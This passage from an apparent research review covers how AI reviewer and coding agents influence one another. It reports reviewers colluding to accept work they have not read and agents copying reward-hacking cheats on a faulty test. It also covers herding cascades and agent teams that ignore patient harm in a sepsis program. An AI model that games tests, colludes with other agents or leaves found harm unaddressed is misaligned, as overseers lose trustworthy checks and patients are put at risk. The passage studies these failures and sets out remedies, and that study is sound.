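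Luo and colleagues tried to train away this habit by rewarding Qwen3.6-27B according to the evidence behind each verdict. Accepting without the log always lost a point, rejecting without it lost nothing, and a right verdict with the log earned a point. They show that penalising the acceptance of faulty work is a poor solution, because the penalty has to grow as the other agent improves. If a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the extra penalty must be above about 11 points when the other agent is right 87 per cent of the time, and above 36 when it is right 95 per cent of the time.

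Joint acceptance fell from 65 to 1 per cent of rounds. When the log did arrive, the trained model accepted as often as before, so it wasn't rejecting everything. The method requires automatically checking whether the reviewer received the evidence, which is often easier than checking whether the reviewer's verdict was right.

### Differences that weaken a price agreement

Collusion between sellers seems more fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, with ten runs for each condition. Two identical agents instructed to value future profits settled on prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one agent pursued only current profit, and to 7 per cent when one couldn't see the other's past prices.

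High prices last only if neither seller undercuts the other. Suppose each earns 10 a round at the high price, 12 in a round when it undercuts, and 6 in every round after the other retaliates. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if a seller values the next round's profit at least (12 − 10)/(12 − 6), or one third, as much as the current round's. If the other seller would notice the undercutting only half the time, this threshold rises to one half. One impatient or poorly informed seller can therefore end the high prices for both.

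The reviewers in Cahyono's game have no such temptation, because each individually earns more by accepting. Differences between them should therefore matter less, and Cahyono's swaps between models support this. When a newcomer from a different model joined an agent that was already colluding, and the reward continued, joint acceptance returned in 69 of 90 runs. The same combinations of models reached it in 38 of 90 runs when both agents were new.

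The pricing results are more relevant to reviewers that trade leniency, since each must give something up now for a favour later. Using models of different sizes might not prevent such collusion. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one kept prices 21 per cent above the competitive level, with the smaller model following the larger one's lead.

### Copying a cheat that worked

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating starts and spreads among AI agents, using about 20,000 agents in 17 preregistered experiments. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule 7 per cent of the time when working alone,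 and 94 per cent of the time after seeing that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat.

These agents may have been learning what the next stage would accept or following an example. Three of the experiments help separate the two effects.

| What the agents knew about acceptance | No cheat in view | A teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% cheated | 64% cheated |
| Passing the visible tests is enough | 44% cheated | 96% cheated |

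Learning about the next stage's standards can explain the rise from 6 to 44 per cent, because those agents had no example to follow. But the example had a larger effect by itself, even when nothing showed whether anyone had accepted it. It may have helped mainly by showing agents how to pass a test that honest code always failed. (The comparison is rough, because the groups come from different experiments.)

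Copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat and penalised the cheater. If agents cared only about what the next stage accepts, a rejection should have stopped them from copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. That figure is harder to interpret because the experiment had no comparison group that saw no cheat. As the table shows, the rate in such a group could be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent.

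Not every agent copies misconduct. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Cahyono's newcomers never accepted unread work without a reward, although their partners did so constantly. One difference is that a newcomer could follow the rule by rejecting work, whereas honest agents in Vaid's experiments had to submit code that failed or give up. Seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14 per cent, even when no cheating was visible. Misconduct may therefore spread most easily where honest work appears to fail.

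Vaid's agents wrote code rather than reviewing it, but a reviewer that sees a hasty approval pass an audit could draw similar lessons. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Warnings also need to arrive early. After an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20 per cent cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, and 82 per cent cheated if it labelled the cheat as accepted.

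### When deferring is rational

A reviewer may also follow earlier verdicts because they are good evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes an informational cascade, in which people do best to follow those ahead of them regardless of their own information.

Suppose that reviewers report in turn on work that is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each makes a check that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and wants only to be right. If the earlier verdicts and its own check together leave the two possibilities equally likely, a reviewer goes with its own check.

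Reviewer 1 reports what its check found. So does reviewer 2, because if its check contradicts reviewer 1's verdict, the two cancel out. Now suppose that both said "sound" but reviewer 3's check finds a flaw. The probability that the work is sound is then

(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.7,

so reviewer 3 says "sound" anyway. It would have said the same if its check had found no flaw, so its report tells reviewer 4 nothing new. Reviewer 4 is therefore in the same position, as is every reviewer after it. *Steering the Herd* (2025) gives the general condition. A cascade starts when the public reports are stronger evidence than a single reviewer's check. Here, two matching reports make the work 84 per cent likely to be sound, while a check is only 70 per cent reliable.

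In a long chain, flawed work ends up in a cascade of approvals about 16 per cent of the time, and adding reviewers doesn't lower that rate. If 21 reviewers with independent errors reported without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority would be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. Shared blind spots would raise this error rate.

A cascade can also collapse easily, because the probability that the work is sound stays at 84 per cent whether two or two hundred reviewers have approved it. If a public test that is right 90 per cent of the time then finds a flaw, the probability falls to 38 per cent.

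The problem is worse if checking reduces a reviewer's payoff. Suppose a right verdict adds 10 and a check subtracts 1. A reviewer that sees no earlier verdicts averages 7 − 1 = 6 by checking and 5 by guessing, so it checks. Reviewer 2 can average 7 by copying reviewer 1. If it also checks, it is still right only 70 per cent of the time, because its check can at best create a tie with reviewer 1's verdict, so it copies. Every later reviewer does the same, and the chain is only as reliable as reviewer 1. An anchor alone doesn't solve the problem, since every reviewer's payoff in this example already depends on the truth, but hiding the earlier verdicts does.

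Language models do follow the crowd, though not always for good reasons. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents from 13 models recommend songs in turn, either independently or with a running count of earlier recommendations. The counts shifted every model away from its independent choices, and separate groups of the same model ended up recommending different songs most often. In an earlier experiment with people, choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but the AI groups showed no consistent correction.

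Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models were less susceptible, but *Position* (2026), a paper about how connections between agents affect safety, reports the opposite. When large models deliberated in sequence, they agreed over 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost no errors. The results may differ because Hashemi and colleagues showed agents only counts, whereas deliberating agents also read one another's reasons, and a more capable model can make a mistaken verdict sound convincing.

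### When nobody owns the result

A chain can fail even if no agent imitates or defers to another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch nearly every case and keep costs low, but no program could do both. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview than for those built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

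Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. Across the models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. In a second task, building a news recommender, these behaviours explained much less of the gap.

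Game theorists model such situations as a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by running a thorough test, and every agent gains 4 points if at least one of them runs it. An agent working alone always runs the test. If nine agents can't coordinate and all follow the same strategy, each runs it only about 16 per cent of the time in equilibrium, and there is a 21 per cent chance that none of them does. Srinivasan's agents may not have made any such calculation. They tended to stay within their assigned tasks, which training to follow instructions would encourage.

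### Which designs have evidence behind them

Assigning responsibility to a specific agent has the most direct evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when the prompt told them to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible didn't reliably help either. The best remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with the power to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

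This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent on all five models, and it mostly closed the gap in the recommender task. Naming a safety lead without the written requirements gave less consistent results. The lead always had the power to fix problems, so the experiment can't show whether a title alone would have been enough. The experiment also tested only versions of Claude.

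The evidence for sealed reports, which reviewers submit before seeing one another's verdicts, is broader, but it is weaker for code. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts with and without a note attributing a low score to an earlier review. The researchers chose that score at random, but seven models gave lower scores on average when they saw the note. On a five-point scale, the average drop was about 0.3 points in most kinds of task but only 0.05 in code review.

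In a separate test on messages with human labels, GPT-4.1 corrected 22 per cent of another classifier's errors when it judged the messages without seeing the classifier's labels, but only 11 per cent when it saw the wrong labels. A warning to ignore earlier verdicts helped in another test on these messages but not in a scoring task, so removing the verdicts is safer.

A code auditor has to see the review eventually, but it could record its own verdict on the code first. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) suggests a similar procedure for AI judges, who could rate an answer blind and then report whether seeing the surrounding discussion changes their rating.

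The evidence is weakest for using different models as a defence against these links. It didn't stop joint acceptance from returning in Cahyono's experiments, and a cascade can form even when reviewers' errors are independent. Which models an operator chooses may matter more than how varied they are. In the log game, joint acceptance was 14 per cent for Gemma 4 31B and 82 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. But a good result in one setting may not carry over to another, so an operator has to test each model in conditions like those it will face.

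Assessing how AI reviewers influence one another need not require testing every possible chain of them. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that measurements of a single agent could predict how posts spread through a network, provided they captured how the agent responded to its contacts' actions. The equivalent for a reviewer would be to measure how often it catches planted flaws when the earlier reviews it sees are careful, careless or absent.
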